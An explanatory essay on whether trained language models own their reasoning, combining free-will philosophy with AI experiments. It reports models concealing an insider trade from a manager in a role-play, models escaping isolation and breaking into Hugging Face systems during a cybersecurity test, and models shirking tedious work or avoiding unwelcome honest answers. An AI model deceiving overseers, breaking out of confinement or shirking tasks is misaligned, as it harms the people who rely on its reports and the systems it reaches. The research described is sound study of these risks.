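# Whether trained AI models reason for themselves, and what human control over them requires

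## What it would mean for a model to reason for itself

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes which words are likely to follow the text so far, adds one, and repeats. Companies use these models to build chat assistants and, increasingly, agents that send email, write code or run tests with little supervision. These systems often state reasons for what they do. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such reasons can belong to the model, or only to the people who wrote its training texts and instructions. They also disagree about what control people need over a system that acts on its own output.

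Suppose a user lists ten numbered options, asks a model to pick one, and then asks why it picked that one. The model replies that it chose option 8 because 8 is an even number. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asked two models nearly the same question, and in one version had already written the reason about even numbers into the model's instructions. In that version the reason is plainly Shkolnikov's. Without that instruction, it is much harder to say whose reason it is, because the user expressed no liking for even numbers and presumably no developer wrote a rule about them.

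### How the answer comes about

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A developer has the model predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of human writing, and adjusts the weights after each error to improve the prediction. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, stresses that during this stage the model always predicts from the true preceding text and never from its own earlier guesses. That is right for basic training, but developers of current chat models usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and training strengthens whatever produced the ones that scored well. In that stage, the model does learn from its own output. After training, the weights do not change in ordinary use.

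Shkolnikov describes text generation as a causal chain. The text so far (the instructions, the question, and any reply already written) puts the model into an internal state, which is a pattern of numbers. From that state, the model computes a score for every token it could produce. A selection rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats with the longer text. The same text always leads to the same state and the same scores.

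Selection is a separate step. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the token with the highest score. Other rules turn the scores into probabilities and draw at random. The usual conversion, called softmax, gives a token with score zᵢ the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens and T, the temperature, is a number that the operator sets. Suppose the reply has got as far as "because 8 is" and only three continuations are in play: "even", "lucky" and "big", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Lowering T to 0.5 lifts "even" to about 87 per cent, and raising it to 2 brings "even" down to about 51. Operators can also discard unlikely tokens before the draw, for instance by keeping only the most probable few. So the same question can produce "even" on one run and "lucky" on the next, although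 nothing inside the model differed between the two runs until the draw.

Developers turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with a harness, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the commands it writes, feeds back the results, stores notes between calls and determines when to stop. Shkolnikov points out that a harness can also change the objective partway through, or send work back when it fails a check. If an agent returns to a broken program forty times with a harness but does not persist without it, its apparent determination came from the harness. Persistence without the harness would not show that the model has an objective, because a bare model keeps producing text until it emits a token that marks the end, whether or not it has one.

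### The sceptical argument

These facts suggest an argument that a model never reasons for itself:

1. Training, input and chance together fix everything that a model outputs.
2. None of these is the model's own doing.
3. Therefore the reasoning in the output is not the model's own.

Shkolnikov defends a narrower version, about where a model's objectives come from. Premise 1 is nearly a plain description, provided that "input" includes whatever the harness feeds in. The dispute is over premise 2, and much of it depends on what "training" means. If training is the process that a developer ran some months ago, the model did not do it, but that process produced the weights, and without the weights there is no model. When the weights turn a question into an answer, it is far from obvious that something other than the model is producing the answer. A woman does not choose her genes, her schooling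 or her first language, yet few people conclude that her teachers are the ones doing her arithmetic.

The sceptic's argument about chance is stronger. Keshet argues that a random draw makes the output unpredictable without giving it an author, and people more open to AI agency tend to agree. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) argues that an AI system could in principle have free will, but he does not base this on randomness or unpredictability. For example, List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and the choice is still his even though his friends can predict it.

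The argument has an older relative that concerns people, and three terms from that debate are useful. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Incompatibilism is the view that if determinism is true, nobody has free will. Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true. Almost 60 per cent of the professional philosophers in a survey that List cites call themselves compatibilists. (Many recent authors use the last two terms for claims about moral responsibility instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* warns.)

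*Compatibilism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the older argument. A person acts freely only if she is the ultimate source of her act. If determinism is true, nobody is the ultimate source of anything she does. So if determinism is true, nobody acts freely. Being an ultimate source is demanding, because something necessary for the act must begin in the person, and no earlier conditions outside her can have guaranteed it.

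If premise 2 relies on the demand for an ultimate source, then it implies that people in a deterministic world don't reason for themselves either, and adding random noise to their brains would not change that. A sceptic about models who still thinks people reason for themselves has to name a relevant difference between the two.

Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which he says requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. To do that, the agent must be able to take its acts as its own, and its states must have intrinsic intentionality, meaning that they are about something for the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C lacks intrinsic intentionality because it is about temperature only for the people who look at it. Keshet thinks language models lack it too. He argues that a model trained only on text has learned words only in relation to other words, and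 that models that also take in images still rely heavily on text.

That is a serious argument about meaning, but his reply to compatibilists is weaker. He grants that free will may be compatible with determinism, but says that models fail even the compatibilist standard because statistical correlations, not reasons, govern their behaviour. "Statistical correlations" describes how the process works at a low level. Whether the process responds to reasons depends on what it does when the reasons change, which we have to check case by case. List makes the general point that one system can be described at several levels. A person is a biophysical system and also an agent who votes and keeps promises, and the first description can be true without making the second false.

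### Four tests of ownership

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "its own", which can mean at least four things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups theories of human self-government into families, and most of the questions in those theories also apply to a model.

To pass the test of internal cause, a system must have an internal state that brings about its output. In List's example, a committee member intends to vote yes and raises her arm. List calls her intention a difference-making cause if she would not have raised her arm without it, and would also have raised her arm with it in other, similar circumstances. A knee that jerks under a doctor's hammer fails the test because no intention makes a difference to it.

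Whether someone responds to reasons depends on what they would have done if their reasons had been different. The Encyclopedia's entry on compatibilism gives the example of Frank Zappa playing the banjo. If Jimi Hendrix had walked in and asked him to play the guitar, Zappa would have put the banjo down, which is a sign that he was playing it for reasons. Someone with a compulsion to wash her hands, by contrast, keeps washing them even when her skin bleeds. Some philosophers require only that a person respond to her own reasoning, whether or not her beliefs are true. A man who starts walking home because he wrongly thinks the last train has left meets this weaker requirement. The difference matters for models because anyone who writes the prompt can put a false statement in it.

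The test of origin is whether the aim merely came from outside. Shkolnikov describes a person who receives a misleading script, with instructions to read it aloud when a certain situation arises. The listeners are deceived, but the plan to deceive them was the scriptwriter's. In its strictest form, the test again requires an ultimate source, and perhaps nobody passes. A milder form lets aims begin outside a person so long as she can still question them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone whose education has removed that ability, so that she seems to be governed by those who indoctrinated her. Philosophers have also imagined much more extreme cases, in which others secretly designed a person.

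Finally, a system endorses an output if it stands behind it, or at least recognises it as its own. A dieter who gives in to a craving for sugar, while wishing it did not sway her, disowns the desire she acted on. Some theories make recognising an act as one's own a condition of ownership. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person owns the process behind his acts only if he takes responsibility for it, which includes seeing himself as an agent. Keshet thinks models clearly fail on this count. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and he holds that it has no capacity to reconcile the two. He offers this as an illustration and reports no experiment on it.

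Even ordinary people can pass one of these tests and fail another. Harry Frankfurt, who developed the best-known theory of endorsement, compared two drug addicts who cannot resist their own desire for the drug. One hates the desire and the other is content with it. On Frankfurt's theory the contented addict acts of her own free will, so she passes the test of endorsement, but she fails the test of responsiveness because good reasons to stop would not stop her. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman who was brought up to believe that women should be subordinate to men and who, on reflection, approves of her role and her own submissiveness. She firmly endorses her values, but people doubt that they are hers because of where they came from. The person with the script might respond to reasons, for example by putting it down if the building caught fire,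 even though the plan they are carrying out is somebody else's.

Endorsement also has a difficulty. If a person can be estranged from a desire, she can also be estranged from her approval of it. That approval then seems to need endorsement too, and it is not clear where this stops.

We can ask four separate questions about the model that cited even numbers. Did an internal representation of evenness lead it to choose option 8, or did the reason first appear when the user asked for one? Would it have picked a different option if the user had ruled out even numbers? Did a preference for even numbers come from the instructions, from patterns in the training text, or from somewhere else? Would the model recognise the answer as its own if someone else had typed it in? The answer to one question does not settle the others, so "the model reasoned for itself" can be true on one reading and false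 on another.

### Consciousness and control

None of the tests depends on whether the system has experiences. List defends leaving consciousness out because free will, as he defines it, can be described from the outside, whereas consciousness exists only from a first-person point of view. A being could conceivably act on goals, choose between options and control its acts while feeling nothing. Shkolnikov likewise defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system, and does not require consciousness. Leaving consciousness out also has a practical advantage, since researchers can change a prompt or an internal state and observe the effect, but they have no agreed way to measure experience. Some philosophers, however, hold that only a conscious being can have real intentions. Keshet comes close to that view in requiring that a state mean something to the system itself,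 although he stays neutral about what such meaning consists in. The objection is strongest for endorsement, because a system might show every outward sign of endorsing an answer even if there is no conscious subject to endorse it.

A system's control over its own acts also differs from people's control over the system. A system controls its own acts to the extent that its own states and its responses to reasons guide them. People control the system to the extent that they can direct, correct and stop it. Meaningful human control, a demanding notion that philosophers and engineers apply to weapons and self-driving cars, is about people's control over the system. An employee can have a great deal of control over her own work while her manager can still overrule her, and a lorry rolling downhill with nobody in the cab is under neither kind of control.

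Even if sceptics are right that models do not reason for themselves, it does not follow that models are easy to control. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their intended isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Shkolnikov, the task prompt supplied the objective, and the harness kept calling the models until they met a stopping condition that people had set. He counts the episode as strong evidence of a control risk, but not as evidence that the models had malicious aims of their own.

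## The secret number and the insider trade: where a model's objectives come from

Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, tried to answer such questions by experiment. His September 2026 preprint is a single study and has not been peer reviewed. He used two models whose weights anyone can download, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. They are small compared with the leading commercial models, but access to the weights let him read the scores they gave to each possible answer before a selection rule picked one.

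Shkolnikov begins with an imaginary machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and won't admit it. This looks like a plan to deceive, even though the second coin's result doesn't depend on the first coin or on what the user would believe. Shkolnikov names four ways researchers can mistake such a machine, or a model, for a deceiver, and he designed experiments around each.

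### A choice that nobody made

In the first experiment, Shkolnikov showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only with DONE. Later he asked which option it had chosen. A reader would naturally assume that the choice existed inside the model in the meantime.

That assumption is wrong because of how these models run. The same text always puts a model into the same state, and every run of the game had the same instructions and the same reply. Suppose the model later answers 3 in one run and 7 in another. Its state was identical in both runs before the final question, so neither answer can be a report of an earlier choice. The answers differ because a random draw selected each one.

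The identical states are unlikely to contain one choice common to all the runs, because the answers were spread over the ten options. A model that always settled on 7 would also pass through the same state every time, but it would then always answer 7.

Shkolnikov then told each model in its instructions that its secret choice was option 8. When he asked later, the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. When he asked for the option's two-digit value instead of its position in the list, both models gave the right value in all 160 cases. He also let the random draw pick an option and left the result in the conversation, and later answers matched it about 99 per cent of the time. So these models can keep a secret if the text contains one. By the same reasoning, a model that wrote a number in private notes before replying DONE, and could still read those notes later,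 would have made a real choice.

Shkolnikov's name for the mistake is deferred commitment: treating a later report of a choice, or of a reason, as evidence that the choice or reason existed earlier. He thinks that Luo and colleagues made it in a similar guessing game, where they interpreted a model's changing answers as drift in what it believed about its secret. In his own version the answers drifted in the same way when there was no secret, and the drift almost disappeared when he supplied one. (He retracted another finding from this experiment, about prompts that order the model to reveal its choice, because his analysis had matched the wrong records.)

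The models' explanations followed the same pattern as their choices. A model explained whichever option had entered the conversation, and when Shkolnikov had supplied a reason in advance, the model repeated it. If a model says it picked 8 because 8 is even, and its instructions didn't include that reason, it may have come up with the reason only when the user asked for one.

### False answers that the model ranked lower

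The second mistake is to infer that a model preferred a false answer because it gave one. Here "preferred" means only that the model scored that answer higher than the other. Shkolnikov asked the models yes-or-no questions about a twenty-line equipment log, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. Sampling sometimes produced the false answer even when the model had scored the true one higher. The selection rule usually discarded the false answer before sampling, but left it available in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false.

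He then let an outside random process, instead of the model, pick between the two answers. It picked the false one about 53 per cent of the time. Someone who read only the transcripts would see a system that often misreports a log it was given, although the model favoured the truth in most of the cases.

Even a real preference for a false answer may be an ordinary error. Shkolnikov counts it as deceit only if the advantage of misleading someone contributes to the preference. Assuming that it does, without testing, is the third mistake he describes, which he calls utility misattribution.

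### The insider trade

To test for such a contribution, Shkolnikov rebuilt a 2023 experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play an investment manager who receives a tip. In his version, the model plays Alpha, a trading system at a fictional firm. A colleague tells Alpha in confidence about a coming merger, and the log records that Alpha bought the shares. A manager called Amy then asks whether Alpha had known about the merger. Shkolnikov measured the probability of the concealing answer as a share of the combined probability of the concealing and truthful answers.

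In one version, the instructions said that Amy already knew about the tip, while in the other she would know only what Alpha reported. Nothing Alpha reported could affect its profits in either version, so the comparison isolates the effect of whether Amy could be misled. The models favoured concealment more when she could be misled, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen.

These averages combine two kinds of question that produced very different effects. Some questions were positive, such as whether non-public information had reached Alpha before the announcement, so Alpha would conceal the tip by answering no. The effect on these was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. Others were negative, such as whether the merger had been unknown to Alpha until it became public, so Alpha would conceal the tip by answering yes. The effect on these was 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen. An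 agent intent on hiding the tip would presumably hide it under either wording. The effect was in the same direction each time, which supports Shkolnikov's claim that the recipient's knowledge matters, but its size depended heavily on whether "no" was the dishonest answer.

It is also unclear why Amy's knowledge matters. A model might take account of what she could come to believe, or a sentence saying that she has seen the tip might make an admission a more natural continuation of the text. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up, but the first attempt failed its manipulation checks, questions that test whether the models registered what the experimenter changed. In the second attempt, the models did not distinguish a manager with partial records from the other cases in the way he had intended. He concludes that the follow-up does not show that the effect works through a change in Amy's beliefs.

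Next Shkolnikov gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns. In some versions concealment saved the profits from the trade, and in others it forfeited them. He argues that if the objective were guiding the answers, it should increase concealment in the first case and reduce it in the second. For positive questions, the objective raised concealment by 12 points for Gemma when concealment saved the profits and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen the figures were 9 and 4. Shkolnikov emphasises that the effect never reversed. But it was smaller when concealment forfeited the profits, as we would expect if the objective had some influence on top of a general association between greedy traders and secrecy. Neither interpretation is secure, because the models also failed the checks on whether they had understood which report would cost Alpha its gains.

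In another version, Shkolnikov told the model that Alpha was fictional and that the model itself would receive a separate score. The score moved the answers more than Alpha's profits did, by about 6 points versus 1 for Gemma and 11 versus 3 for Qwen. He treats this result as exploratory, partly because a point of score and a trading profit are not comparable stakes. In any case, the score was also an objective he had written into the prompt.

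### The objective and the tactic

His last experiment tested where the tactic of concealment came from. The first set of instructions gave Alpha only its role. The second added the objective of keeping the gains and a rule that Alpha would lose them if its report named a non-public source. The third added a sentence telling Alpha to present the trade as the result of public analysis and leave out where the information came from.

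That extra sentence raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen compared with the second version. Shkolnikov also let the models write out their reasoning before they answered. In about 87 per cent of cases, the answer appeared in the reasoning before he had measured the preference, so he cut each text just before the answer. The gap was then about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen.

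The comparison isolates the effect of stating the tactic. If the models had worked out the tactic from the objective and the rule as reliably as they followed it when told, the gap would have been close to zero. But the extra sentence is also a direct instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions, so a large gap is not surprising. The gap does not show that the models never arrived at concealment by themselves in the second version. Shkolnikov fixed the experiment's design before collecting data, but he did not preregister it and settled the analysis rules only after collection had begun.

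If a model conceals the tip without anyone suggesting it, the model may be reproducing the behaviour of the many dishonest traders, real and fictional, in its training texts. The fourth mistake Shkolnikov describes, emergence misattribution, is to conclude that a strategy originated in the model because the model behaved deceptively in a new situation.

### What behaviour leaves open

These results lead to what Shkolnikov calls an identification problem, in which two explanations predict the same observations, so no number of those observations can decide between them. The first explanation is that everything directing the model's behaviour came from the prompt, the training or the harness, and the second is that the model also had an objective of its own. Shkolnikov argues that the first already accounts for all the deceptive behaviour he examined, in his own experiments and in earlier ones,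 so deceptive behaviour cannot establish the second. Following the philosopher Donald Davidson, he counts an objective as the model's only if it causes the behaviour and doesn't merely fit it.

Anyone making such a claim also has to specify which system has the objective. A harness can store a goal in a file and include it in the model's input at every call. The model and the harness together then have a lasting objective, even if the model would do something else without the file. It may be reasonable to call the combination an agent. A company can similarly keep following a written policy after everyone who wrote it has left.

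### Does training rule out ownership?

Shkolnikov's argument about prompts is convincing. When he writes an objective into the instructions and the model acts on it, we have no reason to attribute the objective to the model. His argument about training is harder to accept, because "it could have come from training" has two possible meanings.

It might mean that whatever comes from training is external and so never the model's own. But everything in a model's weights comes from training, so on this reading no experiment could reveal an objective belonging to a model, and we would learn nothing about models from the fact that none has. This reading would also fit badly with Shkolnikov's own examples. He grants that bacteria and the Venus flytrap can have agency because persistent internal states and biological objectives organise their behaviour. But natural selection gave them those objectives,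 and it is as external to a single flytrap as training is to a model.

The difference he suggests is that the environment does not fully specify an organism's internal state. He thinks a machine might need to learn by interacting with the physical world, where a training program or harness does not construct all of its inputs. This describes where the inputs come from, but it doesn't explain why an objective learned from physical inputs would belong to the machine more than one learned from text. Shkolnikov accepts that physical interaction may not create an objective of the machine's own.

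The more modest reading is that if an aim may have come from training, we have not proven that it is the model's own. This reading is better, and it still means that a researcher who observes a surprising lie cannot conclude that the model invented the aim behind it. But it also allows that an aim could begin in training and become the model's own, as a person's aims might begin in her upbringing.

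Training produces some patterns that a particular prompt sets off, and it might also produce standing objectives that organise behaviour across many prompts. Shkolnikov describes something like a standing objective when he says that a truly deceptive model would keep its objective through changes in prompts and tests. As evidence of such an objective, researchers would want to see the same aim under different wordings, roles and harnesses. They would want to see the model find another route when they block the first one, and give up something else for the aim without being asked. They would also want to find an internal state that represents the aim, and to see the pursuit change when they alter that state. Such evidence would make the prompt and the harness poor explanations of the model's aims, though it would not make the model an ultimate source of them.

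### Do models' preferences hold steady?

Research on model preferences provides some evidence of this kind. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models many pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had them state which they would prefer. They then tested whether a single ranking could account for the answers. Their method treats the value of an outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y is

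P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean one unit higher than y, and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that were not used to fit it, the more the answers resemble those of an agent with consistent values.

The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the rankings were ones no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data. If so, the preferences are consistent but come from the texts, and the two readings of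 "it came from training" treat that case differently.

Several critics doubt that the preferences are stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models survey questions about values and changed only the layout, for instance by reversing the order of the answers. This often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. They also report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model is allowed to say that it is indifferent, so a forced choice may produce a ranking even when the model has no preference.

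A different objection is that a ranking of fixed statements proves little if it does not extend to new ones. If a model prefers a treatment that eases a disease over a new museum, it should also prefer a cure over the museum. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 ladders of such statements, each with seven steps from worst to best, and compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives. For each pairing of a ladder with an alternative, a model passed only if its rate of choosing the ladder statement never fell as the statement improved. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of these comparisons without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 per cent, so coherence did not simply grow with size. The test is strict, since one small dip means failure, but these results are still a long way from a settled set of values.

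The rankings also do not seem to motivate the models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models gave consistent rankings in forced choices, and that these rankings predicted about 94 per cent of the choices not used to fit them. They then set writing and translation tasks and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Other models judged the work without knowing what was at stake. Work done for an outcome that the model had ranked high won 51.2 per cent of the time against work done for one it had ranked low, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of the time against work done from the same prompt without the appeal. But models did worse work for harmful causes, so an aversion that their developers had probably trained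 into them did affect their work.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related gap in games. Preferences estimated from models' answers in a separate test did not match the outcomes of their final-round choices. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own monetary payoff, which is one of the easier preferences to predict in humans.

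Studies that infer preferences from what models do give the idea more support. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, like putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, and this difference grew with capability. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Models from different companies ranked types of question similarly. Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent because the goals of training do not easily explain them. For example, the models tended to cut tedious work short even though developers reward them for doing it.

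That would matter for the test of origin, since it suggests preferences that nobody asked for. But a preference that developers did not reward can still come from the model's training texts. There is also a simpler explanation for one of the strongest preferences, which the researchers call leisure-seeking. They built the leisure questions by working backwards from what models wrote when they could write anything, so the models may have been choosing the prompts whose answers they were already most likely to produce.

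Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied medical diagnosis, where a decision depends on how bad a missed illness is compared with a false alarm. They asked four models or model versions for the probability of illness and, separately, for a decision, then worked out which relative weights on the two errors would best explain the decisions. The decisions were fairly consistent with such weights, but the models described their own weights poorly when asked and struggled to adopt different ones given in the prompt. The second failure is some evidence against the view that objectives come entirely from the prompt, because a prompt should then be able to replace them. But the models may simply have had difficulty applying a numerical rule.

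The most direct evidence comes from inside the models. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, searched two models for a pattern of internal numbers that predicts which of two tasks a model will choose. In one of them, Gemma-3-27B, they could move the probability of choosing the first task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent by artificially strengthening the pattern for one task and weakening it for the other. This means the preference causes the model's choices and is more than a summary of its answers.

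But the pattern followed the persona, the character the model was playing. When Gemma played the default assistant, its internal ratings were higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones, and a prompt telling it to be evil reversed the order. The same pattern could also steer the choices of several other personas, so the personas share some of the mechanism for ranking tasks. Gilg and colleagues looked for underlying preferences that stayed the same across all the personas and found no clear sign of them. The assistant's preferences are the best candidates for the model's own, since they appear without any persona prompt, but they come from training and a prompt can reverse them.

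## People designed by others: whether an outside origin takes away ownership

Gemma's default assistant got its preferences from training that people designed. Philosophers have long argued over whether a human being would be responsible for what she does if other people had engineered her choices or character.

Critics usually use these stories, known as manipulation cases, against compatibilism. A compatibilist lists conditions for acting freely, such as responding to reasons. The critic describes a person who meets every condition only because a scientist or a goddess arranged it, and expects us to agree that this person is not responsible. The critic then argues that ordinary people in a deterministic world are no more responsible, because their characters also come from causes they did not choose.

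In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna (2014) understands responsibility in the strong sense of basic desert, meaning that a wrongdoer deserves blame simply for what she freely and knowingly did, even if blaming her would do no good.

### Could Jones have done otherwise?

An older argument against compatibilism, which doesn't involve manipulators, starts from the premise that a person acts freely only if she could have done otherwise. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise, so nobody acts freely. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked the first premise with a story about Jones, who shoots Smith for reasons of his own. Unknown to Jones, Black also wants Smith dead, and has arranged to make Jones shoot if he starts to back out. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems as responsible as any other murderer.

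Critics ask how Black knows whether to step in. Suppose Jones blushes beforehand if he is going to shoot. If the blush, or whatever causes it, guarantees the shooting, then the shooting is determined, and an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible. If there is no such guarantee, Jones can still change his mind after blushing, so he has an alternative.

Derk Pereboom, himself an incompatibilist, tries to escape this dilemma in his chapter of *Four Views on Free Will* (2007), by Fischer, Kane and colleagues. Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. He could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only after giving them a certain amount of attention. He is free to give them that much attention, though he might still cheat if he did. But a neuroscientist has secretly put a device in his brain that would make him cheat if it detected that much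 attention. Joe never pays that much attention, and he cheats without the device. Nothing guarantees his choice in advance, yet he could not have chosen honesty. He could have paid more attention, but he had no reason to think that this would excuse him. Pereboom concludes that Joe is responsible, but admits that there is no good answer when the philosopher David Widerker asks what Joe should have done instead.

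If Frankfurt is right, freedom must depend on something other than having alternatives, and the obvious candidate is the source of the act. McKenna thinks that, for philosophers who take this view, the dispute about determinism depends largely on manipulation cases.

### Professor Plum

Pereboom describes four versions of a murder. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for personal advantage, and he meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. His desire to kill her is not irresistible, and it fits his character. He also wants to be moved by it. He would have held back if he had known that the consequences for himself would be much worse, and he usually follows moral reasons when his selfish ones are weak. The versions differ in how he came to be selfish:

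1. Neuroscientists created Plum and can control him by a device like a radio. Just before he thinks about White, they press buttons that make his reasoning selfish.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to weigh reasons selfishly much of the time, and then left him alone. In his circumstances, the programming leads inevitably to the murder.
3. Plum's home and community trained him rigorously to be just as selfish, when he was too young to prevent it.
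4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world and turned out just as selfish.

Most people feel that Plum is not responsible when scientists are pressing the buttons. Pereboom argues that nothing relevant changes in the later cases. Programming Plum early in life differs from pressing buttons mainly in timing, and it can hardly matter whether the interference comes two seconds or thirty years before the murder. Being shaped by a strict community is less strange, but Plum had no more say in it. A compatibilist might say that Plum is responsible in the ordinary world because nobody else engineers his character there. Pereboom answers by replacing the scientists with a machine that came into being by chance. Plum seems no more responsible under its control. Pereboom concludes that the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that causes beyond his control guarantee what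 he does, which is just as true of ordinary people if determinism holds.

Pereboom has changed the button case in ways that give Plum a better claim to be doing the reasoning himself. In the 2001 version, the scientists produced all of Plum's states, moment by moment, and several critics objected that this leaves no role for Plum himself. In the latest version, which appears in De Marco and Cyr's survey *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), the scientists press a button once, before Plum starts to reason, and he would not have killed White if they hadn't.

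### Ernie and the goddess

The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case in which a man is designed before he is conceived and nobody interferes with him afterwards. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, so she can work out what sort of zygote would grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles that zygote in a woman named Mary. The man, Ernie, is mentally healthy, reasons well and has excellent self-control. Thirty years later, after careful thought, he judges that a certain act is best and performs it, bringing about the event.

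Mele's zygote argument runs as follows:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free or responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, his zygote's origin does not differ significantly from that of any human zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele is undecided about the first premise. Fischer (2011) rejects it in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, starting with an ordinary couple. John and Mary use contraception, it fails, and they have Ernie. Nobody would say that the accident affects Ernie's responsibility for an act he performs thirty years later. Fischer then changes the story a little at a time. The couple want a child, then a child with particular traits, and finally they conceive at a chosen moment because they believe this will lead their son to perform the act. Fischer sees no point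 at which Ernie stops being responsible, and he thinks replacing the couple with Diana makes no difference.

So Ernie seems responsible if we begin with the couple and not responsible if we begin with the goddess. Fischer calls this a stalemate, because the argument gives us no reason to begin with one rather than the other. He concedes that the couple do not show that Ernie is responsible either, so a compatibilist still needs an independent reason to believe that he is.

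Mickelson considers whether Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself, which repeats the demand for an ultimate source. Ernie would not have created himself in a world governed partly by chance either. If this is why he lacks free will, then nobody could have free will in any world, and determinism is not to blame.

### Starting from the ordinary case

McKenna had already used a similar reversal against Pereboom. He calls it a hard-line reply because he resists the judgment that the manipulated person is not responsible. He begins with the ordinary Plum, who can feel guilt, resentment and pride, and who grew up among other people. Someone undecided about determinism should not assume that this Plum is blameless, because that is the question at issue. McKenna argues that if nothing relevant changes between the ordinary Plum and the manipulated one, as Pereboom says, she should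 stay undecided about both. He concludes only that the manipulated Plum is not clearly free of responsibility.

Pereboom replies that people can be undecided in two ways. A person who thinks that no further inquiry could settle the matter would indeed stay undecided throughout. But someone who is still looking for considerations on either side could find one in the button case. If she is confident that Plum is not responsible there, and sees no relevant difference between that case and the ordinary one, she has reason to think he is not responsible in the ordinary case either.

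McKenna concedes that the button case should somewhat reduce confidence that ordinary people are responsible. He thinks other cases should count too. In one, Ann watched a parent die slowly under early and brutal chemotherapy when she was a child, and she came to believe that nobody should squander life. She had no say in what formed that belief, but she regards her past as a source of her autonomy, and most people would hold her responsible for acting on the belief. McKenna also argues that we learned to judge responsibility in ordinary life, so our judgments about Ann deserve more trust than our judgments about radio-controlled professors.

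Pereboom accepts that Ann's case counts against his view, though he thinks we can admire her without holding her responsible. McKenna's harder problem is that he needs us to doubt a reaction that many people find very clear. Even a weaker reaction may be enough for the incompatibilist. As De Marco and Cyr describe his argument, Patrick Todd claims only that manipulation reduces the blame Ernie deserves. Todd thinks compatibilism is still false if determinism also reduces the blame everyone deserves. McKenna is willing to grant that manipulation reduces blame, but denies that this settles the dispute.

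### Present structure or past history

Frankfurt's own theory implies an even harder line. He holds that a person acts freely when she identifies with the desire that moves her, meaning roughly that she wants it to move her. His theory is structural, meaning that only her state of mind at about the time of the act matters, whereas a historical theory also takes account of how her attitudes arose. If Plum fully identifies with his desire to kill White, Frankfurt has to say that Plum acts freely, whoever gave him the desire. Frankfurt's defence is that conditions beyond our control make all of us what we are.

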